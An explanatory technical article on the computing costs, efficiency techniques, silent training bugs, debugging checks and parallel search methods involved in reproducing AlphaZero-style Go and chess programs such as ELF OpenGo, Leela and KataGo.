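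### What the large projects used

For AlphaZero, DeepMind used 5,000 first-generation TPUs to play the games and 64 TPUs to train the network. Tian and colleagues used 2,000 GPUs for self-play and eight for training. Minigo, a Go reimplementation by engineers at Google, used about 800 TPUs. Multiplying the number of processors by the length of the run gives a rough measure of the computation used.

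| Run | Main hardware | Duration | Processor-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 20 blocks | about 2,000 TPUs | 3 days | 16 |
| AlphaZero for Go, 2017 preprint | 5,000 TPUs | 34 hours | 19 |
| AlphaZero for Go, 2018 journal paper | 5,000 TPUs | 13 days | 178 |
| ELF OpenGo, full run | 2,000 GPUs | 16 days | 88 |
| KataGo, second run | about 27 GPUs | 19 days | 1.4 |

The computation needed to reproduce AlphaZero in Go varies ninefold depending on which of DeepMind's papers one tries to match. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) puts AlphaZero's main run at 41 TPU-years. That would be three days on 5,000 TPUs, which matches neither of the two training times for Go.

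TPU-years and GPU-years are also hard to compare. Pascutto assumed that one TPU was equivalent to about one GPU. Tian and colleagues found that their NVIDIA V100 GPUs played one move per second, while DeepMind's TPUs played 2.5. They also cite a public benchmark from December 2018 in which one TPU matched eight V100s. So 5,000 TPUs could be equivalent to between 12,500 and 40,000 V100s.

Reaching even the lower speed took some engineering. A GPU wastes most of its capacity if it evaluates positions one at a time, so Tian and colleagues ran 32 self-play workers on each GPU and evaluated up to 128 positions at once.

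Tian and colleagues report in their paper that the network reached superhuman strength after 9 days and that the full run of 1.5 million training steps took 16 days. Tian's slides give two weeks, which is probably the time to the final network. That network came from step 1.29 million, which training would have reached in just under 14 days at a steady pace.

*Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) reports that Leela Zero relied on GPU time donated by volunteers, so it had no fixed hardware. Wu estimated from the project's published games that its strongest 15-block network took 8.7 million games and the equivalent of 346 billion evaluations by a 20-block network. A V100 at Facebook ran roughly 1,600 such evaluations per second, so this amounts to about seven GPU-years, although most volunteers had slower cards. ELF OpenGo used about twelve times as much computation and was considerably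 stronger.

### One run and few comparisons

A full training run takes so much computation that a team can usually do only one, and it has to answer most questions about the method with smaller experiments. The short c_puct runs by Tian and colleagues are one example. To test the virtual loss constant, they took an already trained network and had copies with different constants play against the default of 1. A constant of 0.5 did equally well, while 0.1 won 22% of its games and 2.0 won 32%. This shows that 1 is a reasonable choice for matches, but virtual loss also affects the training games, and the test doesn't show what a network would learn from games played with another value.

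Facebook's researchers compared the training procedures of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero on small 5-block networks, training each for 12 hours on the same hardware. The network trained with AlphaZero's procedure won all 100 games. That procedure doesn't make machines wait for one another, and on Facebook's cluster it produced training games more than five times as fast, so the network may have won only because it learned from more games. The experiment is good evidence that AlphaZero's procedure makes better use of a cluster, but it can't show whether AlphaGo Zero's 55% test improves learning from a given number of games.

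Long, large runs also make people reluctant to start over. If a team finds a mistake ten days into a run on 2,000 GPUs, restarting would throw away 55 GPU-years of computation, so the team may be tempted to fix the program and carry on. Something like this happened with the ELF prototype, whose code changed during training, and Minigo's developers also kept adjusting their code during an early run. Nobody can train the resulting network again from a written description, though this may well be the best way to get a strong player.

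Leela Zero began as a fairly close copy of AlphaGo Zero, including a test for new networks. Wu learned from some of its developers that, from around its 132nd network, the project also trained on games generated by Facebook's much stronger ELF network. This gave the volunteers a better program, but the later networks are no longer clean evidence of how strong Leela Zero would have become through its own self-play alone.

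When computation is scarce, differences from AlphaZero can also remain even though developers would like to remove them. KataGo took its rule for evaluating untried moves from Leela Zero. By the time Wu wrote his paper, he knew from Matthew Lai's forum posts that AlphaZero initially scores such moves as losses. Experiments by the Minigo developers suggested that this leads to deeper searches and perhaps faster learning. Wu was keen to try it but hadn't had the chance.

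### How KataGo cut the cost

KataGo, a Go program by David Wu of the trading firm Jane Street, learns from self-play without human games, starting with random moves. Its second serious run, in May and June 2019, took 19 days on an average of just under 27 V100 GPUs. It produced a program slightly stronger than ELF OpenGo when both searched the same number of positions. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports the total as 513 GPU-days.

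ELF OpenGo's final network took about 27,500 GPU-days, 54 times as much as KataGo's. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* puts the saving at roughly a factor of 50. This may overstate it somewhat, because ELF OpenGo probably trained for longer than it needed to. Tian and colleagues thought, based on its win rates during training, that half as many steps at each learning rate could have given similar strength. Half of their full run is 16,000 GPU-days, which would reduce the saving to a factor of about 30.

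To find out which techniques reduced the computation, Wu retrained the program several times, leaving out a different technique each time. The 2020 revision of his paper reports how much longer each run took to reach a given strength. Each run lasted about two days.

| Technique removed | Increase in training time |
|---|---|
| Predicting the score and the owner of each point | 1.65 times |
| Pooling information from the whole board | 1.60 times |
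| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | 1.55 times |
| Mixing long and short searches | 1.37 times |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30 times |
| Forced simulations and target pruning | 1.25 times |

The most valuable technique, used in KataGo, is to train the network to predict the final score and who will own each of the 361 points at the end of the game, as well as who will win. In AlphaZero's training, the policy output gets a detailed target for every move, but the value output gets only one new piece of information per game, the result. If a player loses because a large group of stones unexpectedly died, the network needs many such games to learn what went wrong. KataGo's extra targets show directly which stones died, so its network can learn from fewer games.

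AlphaZero's network consists of convolutional layers, in which the values at each point depend only on neighbouring points in the layer before, so information needs many layers to cross the board. KataGo addresses this weakness with pooling layers at a few places in its network. Each one computes the average and the maximum of each channel over the whole board and makes them available at every point. This helps in Go because the best move in one corner can depend on threats in another, or on who is ahead.

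KataGo's Go-specific inputs supply information that AlphaZero had to learn, such as which stones are close to capture and which ones the opponent can catch in a ladder, a forced chase that can run across the entire board. Beginners understand ladders after a few examples, but ELF OpenGo never fully mastered them. KataGo calculates them with ordinary code and includes the results in the network's input. It also stops a training game once the remaining moves can't affect the outcome.

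Mixing long and short searches is a compromise between the needs of the two outputs. The policy output needs long searches, because a short one rarely finds anything that the network didn't already suggest. The value output would benefit more from a larger number of games. Early in the first run, KataGo searched a random quarter of its moves with 600 simulations and the others with 100, and it trained only on positions from the long searches. The average cost of a move is then

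0.25 × 600 + 0.75 × 100 = 225 simulations

KataGo can play about 2.7 games with the computation that one game would take at 600 simulations per move. Those games produce only two-thirds as many policy targets as the single game would, but this is a good trade if training is limited by a lack of game results.

Predicting the opponent's reply works similarly to predicting ownership. The network has an extra output for the reply. The search never uses this output, but learning to predict the reply seems to help the network represent the position better. Wu gave this target a weight of 0.15, compared with 1 for the main policy target.

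Forced simulations help the search to discover moves that the network underrates. AlphaZero's random noise at the root sometimes leads the search to an unlikely move, but one or two simulations often aren't enough to see why such a move is good. Once KataGo has tried a move at the root, it gives it at least

sqrt(2 · P · N_total)

simulations, where P is the move's probability after the noise and N_total is the number of simulations so far. A move with a probability of 2% in a search of 600 simulations gets about five. Most of these moves turn out to be bad, and the network shouldn't learn to play them. So before KataGo stores the visit shares as a training target, it removes simulations that the search would not have chosen if it had known the final values. This is target pruning.

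If the effects of the six techniques are independent, training without any of them would take about nine times as much computation, which leaves a factof roughly five or six to explain. Some of that must come from starting with small networks. Wu estimates that the computation needed to evaluate a position is proportional to the number of blocks times the square of the number of channels. KataGo's first network had 6 blocks and 96 channels, so it needed about 1/24 as much computation per position as the 20-block, 256-channel network that ELF OpenGo used from its first random game. KataGo also ran fewer simulations per move. The experiments don't show how much each of these differences contributed, and the effects of the six techniques could be larger or smaller in a full run than in a two-day one.

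In the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says that DeepMind deliberately kept AlphaZero simple to show that a plain method could beat the older programs, which left many easy improvements for others to find. On this view, reproducing AlphaZero took so much computation partly because faithful reproductions left those improvements out.

### The bugs in the first run

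KataGo's first two runs both used all six techniques, so the techniques can't explain why the second was faster. The first run, in February 2019, took seven days on up to 35 GPUs. The second passed it after three and a half days on slightly less hardware. Wu wrote in the forum thread *A new run of KataGo released* that the program now learned twice as fast.

His explanations differ slightly. KataGo's history of its training runs credits "much-improved hyperparameters" (better settings) and unspecified improvements. Its *Releases* page also mentions better settings. The Jane Street post instead credits "some major bugfixes and minor optimizations". None of the three names the bugs or says how much of the gain came from fixing them.

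KataGo's first run reached professional strength, and Wu published a paper on its efficiency, while the program still had what he later considered major bugs. An outsider could not have known from the results that something was wrong, because KataGo was already about five times as efficient as Leela Zero at the strongest level KataGo reached, and up to a hundred times as efficient early in training.

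The third run, which ended in June 2020, took 12 to 14 days to surpass the second run's final network, and Wu estimates that it was 1.5 to 2 times as efficient. It lasted 157 days in total on up to about 46 GPUs, or roughly 18 GPU-years. Since then, KataGo has moved to a public run for which volunteers generate the games. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* puts the training behind the networks available in 2022 at over 15,000 GPU-days, about 30 times as much as the second run. Matching ELF OpenGo now took much less computation, but Wu and the volunteers used much of the saving to make KataGo stronger.

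KataGo is strong evidence for DeepMind's claim that a program can reach superhuman Go without human games. But it isn't a reproduction of AlphaZero's method, because it includes knowledge of Go that DeepMind chose to leave out. The four techniques that don't depend on Go together reduce the computation needed by a factor of about 3.6. A version restricted to them would probably still have needed much less computation than ELF OpenGo, though it too would have differed from the algorithm DeepMind described.

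### Learning from a handful of simulations

Simulations account for nearly all of the computation in self-play, so the most direct way to reduce it is to run fewer of them. But cutting too far works badly in AlphaZero. Wu found that learning suffered when he gave every move only 200 simulations.

If the policy gives three moves probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and only the third wins, a program that picks moves at random from the policy wins 10% of the time. A search with two simulations will try only the more likely moves, unless noise happens to favor the third. If the program then plays the most visited move, it always loses, so search has made it weaker. Training on the visit counts will make the winning move even less likely.

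In 2022, Ivo Danihelka and colleagues at DeepMind published a search that avoids this problem, in *Policy improvement by planning with Gumbel*. It begins by drawing a random number g(a) for each move a from the Gumbel distribution, a standard bell-like curve with a long tail on one side. If the program simply played the move with the highest

g(a) + log p(a)

it would choose each move with exactly its policy probability p(a). The Gumbel search takes the few moves with the highest totals as candidates, so even an unlikely move has some chance of a place. It runs simulations to estimate the value q(a) of each candidate, and plays the one with the highest

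g(a) + log p(a) + σ(q(a))

where σ is a function that increases with q.

This can't do worse than the policy on average, provided the values are accurate. Let a₀ be the move with the highest total before the search, which is the move the policy alone would have played. Any other candidate starts with a lower total, so it can overtake a₀ only if it has a higher value, which makes every switch an improvement. In the example, the third move is now a candidate in some searches, and if σ is large enough, the program plays it in all of those searches.

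The search also has to use its simulations where they help most. With 16 simulations and four candidate moves, it first gives each move two simulations, then drops the worse half and gives each remaining move four more. AlphaZero's rule would instead give many of the 16 to the move the policy already favours.

The last change is to the training target. After two simulations, visit shares can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, which makes them a very crude target. The Gumbel method instead adjusts the policy's probabilities according to the estimated values and fills in a reasonable estimate for moves the search didn't visit, so the network gets a usable target for every legal move.

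Danihelka and colleagues matched the best earlier results in Go and chess, and did much better than earlier methods when simulations were few. *MiniZero* (2023), which compares these algorithms on small-board Go, Othello and Atari games, reports that more simulations generally gave stronger play in the two board games. The guarantee depends on accurate values, which an untrained network doesn't have. Still, a small team can now start with 16 or 32 simulations per move and expect the program to learn something.

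Someone who uses this search is no longer reproducing AlphaZero's method, because it replaces the rule for choosing moves at the root and the policy target. But it keeps the same loop of search, self-play and training with no human games, so a success with it would support the broader claim that this loop can produce a strong player.

### A reimplementation run by a coding agent

Reproducing AlphaZero took human labour as well as computation. ELF OpenGo had seven authors, and volunteers worked on the Leela projects for years. Eric Jang's *AutoGo*, a 2026 Go reimplementation, is an attempt to automate much of this labour. Jang asks Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to run the experiments and gives it feedback as it interprets the results. The repository includes one set of instructions for automatically improving a chosen measure, such as the number of moves per second, and another for running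 single experiments.

The hardware is modest, with one computer sending jobs to four machines with workstation GPUs. Prime Intellect, a computing company, donated the GPU credits. Jang doesn't give a total cost, or a rating for comparing the program's strength with that of ELF OpenGo or KataGo.

He found it very useful to have Claude go through the training loop step by step and point out when an iteration was becoming unstable, which earlier developers had to do themselves. He writes that he still wasted a lot of time on software for distributing the work, and ended up starting each job through a plain remote login, which was also easy for Claude to use.

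According to the project's description, the best network "plays OK" but doesn't properly judge life and death, which in Go means whether a group of stones can escape capture. Jang blames the Tromp-Taylor scoring rules he used, which count every stone left on the board at the end as alive. Players therefore have to capture stones that are already doomed, whereas human players normally leave them in place and agree to remove them after the game. A program trained only on Tromp-Taylor games may misjudge positions that human players consider finished.

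The rules are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because AlphaZero, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo all trained with them and became superhuman. Wu considers them close enough to ordinary rules that small adjustments are enough for practical use. In KataGo, he changed the scoring so that a player owns completely secure territory even if it contains dead enemy stones, and he trained the network to predict who owns each point. AutoGo may need more training, or it may have a mistake elsewhere that looks like a problem with the rules. Jang was still working on a fix.

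AutoGo follows AlphaZero's general method but hasn't been shown to match its strength. Jang says the project is less about mastering Go than about automating the researcher, and a weaker player is good enough for that. The project does suggest that one person with donated hardware can now build and run the whole loop, whereas Facebook needed a team and 2,000 GPUs in 2018. Making the player superhuman still requires finding out why the network misjudges groups of stones, which the agent hasn't yet made easy.

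## Which silent errors weaken a player without stopping its training?

Many programming mistakes crash the program or make it play nonsense, so people find them quickly. A silent error lets the program learn but makes it weaker, which can look much like too little training. This makes AutoGo's trouble with groups of stones hard to diagnose.

### Why a faulty program keeps improving

Training fits the network to whatever inputs and targets the program supplies, so if the program scrambles the input the same way every time, the network can learn to use the scrambled version. AlphaZero tolerates quite different encodings of the same information. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), the alternatives DeepMind tried also worked, though training was somewhat less efficient. A consistent mistake is in effect another encoding, usually a clumsy one, so the training loss still falls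 and play still improves. Errors tend to do more harm when they are inconsistent, for example when the program builds its input one way in training and another way in play.

Minigo's first run, on a 9×9 board in November 2017, reached the level of a decent amateur in two weeks despite a bug. *Results*, the developers' log of the project's training runs, says that batch normalization, a step that rescales the numbers inside the network, was "entirely wrong". The developers think this slowed progress about tenfold. The run was supposed to show that the code worked, and they wrongly took it as a sign that the full-size board would go well too. The small board was also no longer a reliable test, since broken code had passed it.

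Self-play ratings can also miss a drop in strength, because a network can beat its predecessor and still have become worse against other opponents. Tian and colleagues rated ELF OpenGo during training by matching each network against an earlier one from the same run. These ratings missed a drop between steps 300,000 and 400,000 that showed up when the team rated the same networks in a round-robin tournament.

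### Turning the board for Black

AlphaZero's network receives a chess position as a stack of 8×8 grids called planes. One plane marks the player's own pawns with ones, another marks the opponent's knights, and so on. More planes show earlier positions. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) explains that counters go in directly as numbers. The policy output is 8×8×73 because it covers 73 ways of moving from each of the 64 squares.

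The program gives the network every position from the perspective of the player to move. When that player is Black, the program flips the board top to bottom and swaps the colours, so the network always plays up the board and doesn't have to learn chess separately for each colour. The network's moves refer to the flipped board, so the program has to flip them back. A reply in *Input planes for neural network*, a thread on Leela Chess Zero's mailing list, warns a newcomer about this step.

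In December 2017, within two weeks of the preprint, three hobbyists known on GitHub as Akababa, benediamond and Zeta36 were rebuilding AlphaZero for chess. While reading the code of Akababa's program, Chess-Zero, benediamond noticed a function called flip_policy and realised that his own version lacked one. He and Zeta36 had been wondering why that version's training didn't converge (Akababa, 2017, "Finally multithreading!").

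Suppose White's best move in some position is to bring the knight from g1 to f3. In the mirrored position, with Black to move, the best move is to bring the knight from g8 to f6. The network gets the same piece planes in both cases.

| | White to move | Black to move |
|---|---|---|
| Best move on the real board | g1 to f3 | g8 to f6 |
| Knight's square in the network's input | g1 | g1 |
| Correct training target | g1 to f3 | g1 to f3 |
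| Target with the error | g1 to f3 | g8 to f6 |

The error gives the network the same input with two different targets. If nothing else in the input shows whose turn it is, the policy loss for this pair is lowest when the network gives each move a probability of 0.5. That minimum is −log 0.5 ≈ 0.69, whereas a correct program could bring the loss close to zero.

The program may still play the right move, because it deletes illegal moves and rescales the rest. White can't move a knight from g8, so the move from g1 goes back up to 100%. The same happens for Black, because the program reads Black's moves without flipping them. The damage appears only when both moves are legal. If White has rooks on d4 and d5 and the best move is from d4 to h4, the faulty target for the mirrored position is d5 to h5, and half the probability goes to the wrong rook.

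Fixing this error only halfway would be worse than leaving it alone. The programmer has to flip Black's moves in two places, when storing the search's visit counts for training and when reading the network's output during play. With only the first correction, the network learns to output g1 to f3 for Black too, but the program looks up g8 to f6, which has a probability near zero. After rescaling, Black's probabilities are little better than noise.

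Akababa pointed out that DeepMind's input has an extra plane for the side to move. With that plane, a network could learn the two sets of targets separately, though benediamond replied that it would have to learn the whole mapping again for Black. So the missing flip may not fully explain why his training failed, and nobody in the thread reported what happened after the fix. Akababa advised making sure the inputs and outputs are correct.

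A program that flips its input board but rotates its moves by 180 degrees would have another error. In *A0 subtlety* (jackd and Shawul, 2019), a TalkChess thread, jackd asked whether Black's move from g8 to f6 should become b1 to c3. That would be right if the program rotated the board, but rotation puts the king on the queen's square. Shawul answered that he flips the board, which gives g1 to f3.

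### Planes that Leela's engine left wrong or empty

Until about mid-April 2018, Leela Chess Zero's first engine, lczero, had a related error in its history planes, which show earlier positions. The program should orient all of these planes for the player who is to move now, but lczero didn't. Lyashuk wrote in *A0 subtlety* that the developers believed this had used up some of the network's capacity, "but it somehow still worked". A network with the error played in the Top Chess Engine Championship. The engine had made the same mistake in training and in play, so the network had learned to play despite it.

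When the developers fixed the engine to flip the input planes correctly, they had to restart training because the existing network had been trained on the old inputs. Leela Zero, the Go project, had an early mistake in the order of its input planes. Its release notes list the correction on 30 October 2017, in a version that also began marking network files with a version number.

The repair to lczero seems to have introduced a new error. In May 2018 the developers found that the engine left two planes unused, although the training code had been filling them. One held the fifty-move counter. In chess, a player can claim a draw when both sides have made 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, so the counter shows how close the draw is. The other contained only ones, which helps the network find the edge of the board. *Large Elo fluctuations starting from ID253* (Leela Chess Zero, 2018) dates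 the error to the flip repair in one place and to version 0.5 in another. These may be the same event, since the old engine's release notes mention critical fixes in version 0.5 to how history reached the network.

The network couldn't simply adapt to this error, because its input differed between training and play. It learned to use a counter that ranged from 0 to 99, but during play the counter was always 0. That value is correct just after a capture or a pawn move, so the error was largest in long manoeuvring endgames. The developers had also noticed unusually large weights on the counter's input plane, which they couldn't explain. All the other planes held only zeros and ones, so a missing counter could change the input far more than a misplaced piece.

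Lyashuk and another contributor, Trevor, found the error independently, and version 0.10 corrected it. Leela's rating jumped for one round of training and then resumed falling. The developers had not expected the correction to stop the decline. They concluded that the larger cause was overfitting, caused by the balance between self-play and training. The jump is the best available estimate of the error's effect, but it is rough because Leela's rating was fluctuating anyway.

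The fifty-move rule caused more trouble than this. Until version 0.8, the official test matches called a draw after 50 turns, counting each player's turn separately, when the rule requires 100. Lyashuk again listed a fifty-move fix in August 2018, this time for the new run Test20, and wrote that Leela could now use the counter (*Training run reset*, Leela Chess Zero, 2018). He didn't explain what had still been wrong. The previous run, Test10, had apparently done without a working counter and was "undoubtedly a success", so the counter can't have mattered much to overall strength. Test20 can't show how much the fix helped, because the developers changed c_puct, the batch size and several other things at the same time.

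### Evaluations borrowed from another game

Running the network is slow, so Leela keeps its recent outputs in a cache and reuses them when a position comes up again. But the network's input includes earlier positions, and players can reach the same board through different move orders. For example, 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bc4 and 1.Nf3 Nc6 2.e4 e5 3.Bc4 lead to the same board. The positions just before 3.Bc4 are also identical, but the ones before that are not. A cache that checks only the current and previous positions will return the first line's evaluation for the second.

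In Lc0, the engine that replaced lczero, the cache compared fewer earlier positions than the programmers specified. According to Lc0's release notes, they set the number to seven for training games, but every setting from two to seven behaved like a setting of one. This is probably the cache error in Lyashuk's August announcement. The lczero developers had corrected their own cache in version 0.9 by making it compare the full history. They expected this to matter most in self-play, where searches are short and a single wrong evaluation has more weight.

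Nobody seems to have measured the effect of the cache error. Leela's network depends on history, and a Leela Chess Zero (2018) blog post describes some of its moves as horrendous when it receives a position with no history. The cache error was milder because it replaced one real history with another that led to the same board.

Lc0 also miscounted repetitions. A chess game is drawn if the same position occurs three times, but Lc0 never counted a position that arose from a pawn's two-square advance. Such a pawn can sometimes be captured on the next turn as if it had moved only one square (en passant), and positions with different possible captures don't count as the same. Lc0 treated the position as different even when no such capture was possible.

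Lc0 can undercount how often a position has occurred, which Lyashuk called a minor bug that would probably have little effect. Suppose White opens 1.e4 and both players then move a knight out and back twice. The position after 1.e4 has now occurred three times, but Lc0 counts two. If Black brings the knight out again, the position after that move also occurs for the third time, and Lc0 counts it correctly, so the draw comes one turn late.

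### Stale statistics and a stray factor

For each channel in a layer, batch normalization subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. During training, the program calculates these statistics from the current batch of positions. In play there may be only one position to evaluate, so the program uses stored values, normally running averages over recent batches.

Tian and colleagues found that ELF OpenGo's stored batch-normalization statistics lagged behind the network as it changed. If a channel's mean has risen to 2.6 while the stored mean is still 2.3, and the standard deviation is 0.5, every number in that channel comes out 0.6 standard deviations too high. The network uses the stored statistics when it plays games, so it plays more weakly than its training loss would indicate. The loss doesn't show the error because training uses fresh statistics.

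They fixed it by pausing after every 1,000 training steps, running the network on 50 batches and storing the plain average of the statistics. They report "noticeably improved and consistent performance" but give no figure. They also added the option to PyTorch, the library they used.

Minigo had cruder errors of the same kind. Early in its second run, the developers found that batch normalization was wrong in the layers leading to the value output. They corrected it but did not realise until after about 500,000 games that the policy layers needed the same correction. The policy error then dropped sharply. The network still opened almost every game on the 3-3 point near the corner, and the developers wondered whether the faulty early generations had left it stuck on that move.

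Irpan (2017) describes an extreme case from a different reinforcement learning project. He ran his program on one input at a time in training mode, which subtracts the mean of the inputs from each one. With only one input, the result was always zero, so the program chose its actions without any information from the input. He took days to notice because reinforcement learning results vary so much that a poor one is weak evidence of a bug.

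ELF OpenGo's other documented error was in the loss function. For a time, the program multiplied the policy term by 1/362 when calculating updates to the network. Go has 362 moves, counting the pass, so someone may have averaged over the moves instead of summing, though Tian and colleagues don't explain how it happened. Very roughly, 500,000 training steps would then push the policy as far as 1,400 normal ones. The penalty on large parameters kept its usual size, so it became 362 times stronger relative to the policy term.

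The player still reached about amateur dan level, the strength of a good club player, and then improved extremely slowly. In a hobby project, this would look like a successful run that needed more computation. Tian and colleagues take it as a sign that tree search with only a value output has a low skill ceiling in Go. The accident doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the network still had a policy, though a badly trained one, and they describe no run without a policy.

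### How to catch such errors, and what the checks miss

Lyashuk discovered Leela's flipping errors because Lc0, which he was writing, gave different outputs from lczero. Two engines given the same network and position should produce the same probabilities and value, apart from rounding. If they don't, a programmer can find the difference by comparing their input planes number by number.

After the fifty-move repair, the two engines agreed almost exactly on the network's output and the search. The developers thought this meant that no major bugs were left, "or both lczero and Lc0 have the same bugs". The second possibility was reasonable to raise because overlapping groups of people had written both engines from the same papers, so a misreading could easily end up in both. The cache and repetition errors were found three months later. Comparing single positions would probably not have exposed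 the cache error, because it occurs only when the cache already holds the same board from another line.

It also helps to check that the engine and the training code build the same network input from a position in a stored game. This would have exposed Leela's empty planes immediately. The anonymous hobby project *AlphaGo Zero — How a Neural Network Learns Go from Scratch* had the same kind of mismatch. It used history planes in training but not in the search, and its developer noticed only after five versions. The check will miss an error in a function that both pieces of code call.

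Developers can test a Go network without a second program by checking how it values rotated and reflected positions. All eight versions of a position have the same true value, so the network should give them similar values. During Minigo's third run, the value error fell suspiciously far below 0.6, the level the developers expected from DeepMind's paper. An error of 0.6 corresponds to predicting the winner with full confidence and being right 85% of the time, since 0.15 × 2² = 0.6. The developers then found that the network gave rotated copies of the same board wildly different values. Both findings suggested a problem with the training data, and the developers eventually traced it to a rewrite of the data code that had left the network learning from what was practically noise.

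A programmer can't expect exact agreement across rotated boards from a network like AlphaZero's, which Silver and colleagues didn't train on such boards. In chess, the programmer can test the network by swapping the players instead. If the network has no input for the side to move, a position and its colour-swapped mirror image should produce exactly mirrored results.

The mirror test works best on an untrained network with random parameters. A network that has trained with the board-turning error gives the knight moves 0.5 each, so White's move and Black's mirrored move have equal probabilities and the program passes. In an untrained network the two outputs are unrelated, so the program fails the test. Errors that treat both colours alike, such as a missing fifty-move counter, pass whether or not the network is trained, and so do errors outside the network. For example, Minigo at one point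 chose its first 31 moves at random, which gave Black 16 random moves and White 15. This was a small handicap for Black that no test of single positions would reveal.

Another common check is to train on a tiny data set. The GitHub exercise *debugging challenge*, which contains at least seven deliberate bugs, suggests overfitting a single batch. A large network should be able to memorise a few dozen positions. If it can't, something between the input and the loss is probably broken.

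The programmer has to know what loss to expect. When the target is spread over several moves, as visit shares usually are, the minimum of cross-entropy is above zero, so even a perfect prediction has a loss. In CodinGame's *AlphaZero like implementation for Oware Abapa game*, a hobbyist reports huge policy losses for nearly perfect predictions and concludes that cross-entropy was the wrong formula. He switched to a measure that subtracts this minimum, which is easier to read but trains the network in the same way.

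A network will memorise wrong targets as readily as right ones, so this check misses the board-turning error unless the batch contains mirrored positions. It would probably miss ELF OpenGo's errors too, because the network still learns the batch eventually with the policy term weighted at 1/362, and the stored statistics catch up once the parameters stop changing.

Solved games allow a more direct test, because a perfect solver can check every move. *Training a Connect Four Agent* uses this method to measure AlphaZero.jl's error rate on positions from different stages of the game. In *Connect Four AlphaZero from Scratch*, several AI coding agents each had to build the whole system, and their programs then played a solver. The first player can win Connect Four by avoiding serious mistakes. The program built by Claude Opus 4.7 won seven of its eight games as first player, and none of the other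 agents' programs won more than two. Eight games is a small sample, but a gap that large is hard to attribute to luck.

Low agreement with a solver doesn't prove that a program has a bug. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) describes an ordinary AlphaZero program whose moves agreed with a Connect Four solver in only 59% of sampled positions. Extra training targets from the solver raised this to 77%, but the program still played no perfect games. The score is more useful for comparing two versions of the same program, where a sudden drop after a code change is a clear warning.

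Nobody has solved full-size Go, but ladders have clear answers. Tian and colleagues collected 100 of them from online games and tested ELF OpenGo on them throughout training. The program kept making mistakes, and they suspected the cause was that convolutional networks are badly suited to ladders. Minigo had the same weakness for several runs. Its developers then changed the starting value of untried moves to a loss, as DeepMind had done, and got their first network that read ladders consistently. So the search caused at least part of what had looked like a limit of the network.

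Tablebases list the correct result of every chess endgame position with few pieces. *On the Road to Perfection* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2021) used them to count Leela's mistakes with three and four pieces on the board, testing both the raw policy and the full search. Separate tests help to locate a fault, because if the policy picks the right move and the search regularly rejects it, the problem may lie in the value output or the search code.

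Test positions can also make a sound player look faulty. Most chess test suites give the position of the pieces but not the moves that led to it. This makes no difference to a traditional engine, but Leela plays much worse on such positions than it should. Supplying the last one or two turns restores its normal play.

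## How does searching in parallel change what the search finds?

A program with no bugs can still search differently from the algorithm in DeepMind's papers. In that algorithm, each simulation uses the results of all earlier ones, so simulations have to run one after another. But GPUs and TPUs are fast only when they evaluate many positions at once. To use such a chip fully on a single game, a program has to start new simulations before the previous ones finish, so it usually visits somewhat different positions.

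### Why the search is hard to run in batches

Evaluating positions in batches is much faster than evaluating them one at a time. In *Batch Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Cazenave (2021) measured 38 evaluations per second on an RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer graphics card, when the network received one position at a time, and 995 when it received 32. A batch of 32 took only about a quarter longer than a single position.

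Suppose a program starts four simulations at once from the chess position with moves A, B and C. The PUCT rule is deterministic, so all four follow the same path to the same unevaluated position, which programmers call a collision. The network is deterministic too, so it returns the same evaluation four times, and the program learns no more than from one simulation. *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Oren, de Vries and colleagues, 2026) gives these two properties as the main reasons the search is hard to run in parallel. Older tree searches had only the first problem. They evaluated a position by playing random moves to the end of the game, so a second random game from the same position gave new information.

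Some other searches can use batches without any loss. A minimax search, the kind traditional chess engines use, may need the value of every move in a position before it can continue, so a program can evaluate all the resulting positions together without wasting any evaluations. *Study and improvement of search algorithms in two-players perfect information games* (2025) calls this child batching and notes that it doesn't work for Monte Carlo search, which never evaluates all the moves of one position in a row.

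Brian Lee pointed out on his blog, Modern Descartes, in December 2017 that the AlphaGo Zero paper describes a sequential algorithm but also mentions evaluating positions in batches of eight. The simplest way to do both is to play eight games at once and take one position from each, so that every search still runs exactly as published. ELF OpenGo filled most of its batches this way, although each of its self-play workers also had eight threads. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) describes a chess program trained on eight GPUs in two and a half days. It also combines requests from many games, so no single search has to examine several positions at once.

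Lee pointed out, however, that the games end at different times, which leaves gaps in the batches. A program that finishes eight games every eight minutes also delivers its first training data later than one that finishes a game every minute. And the method doesn't help in a match, where the program plays only one game. Lee estimated that searching a single tree in parallel let AlphaGo Zero run about 50 times faster. He attributed a factor of 32 to using four TPUs with batches of eight, and up to another factor of two to preparing the next batch while the TPUs are busy.

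### Leaf, root and tree parallelization

Researchers had worked out three ways to divide a single search among several workers long before AlphaZero, in 2007 and 2008.

Leaf parallelization follows one simulation at a time to a new position, which all the workers then evaluate. Averaging their results gives a more reliable estimate when the workers use random playouts, but it is pointless with AlphaZero's network because every worker would get the same number.

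Root parallelization gives each worker its own tree and combines the visit counts at the end. The workers don't have to communicate during the search, so the total number of simulations grows in proportion to the number of workers. But each tree is only as deep as one worker can make it, and Oren and colleagues note that with a deterministic network the trees are much alike. The noise that AlphaZero adds at the root in training games would make them differ somewhat. Another version assigns different root moves to different workers, which avoids the duplication but searches bad moves as much as good ones.

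In tree parallelization, all workers search one shared tree. Most strong Go programs use this method, and it is the only one of the three that can make a deterministic search much deeper. It needs a way to send workers down different paths, usually virtual loss.

### A batch of four simulations

With virtual loss, the program treats every unfinished simulation as if it had already ended in a loss for the player choosing the move. Let t be the number of unfinished simulations that have gone through a move. On the −1 to 1 scale, where a loss is worth −1, the program temporarily uses

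N′ = N + t

Q′ = (N · Q − t) / (N + t)

in the PUCT formula, and adds the unfinished simulations to the parent's visits as well. When the network returns a value, the program removes the virtual loss and records the real result.

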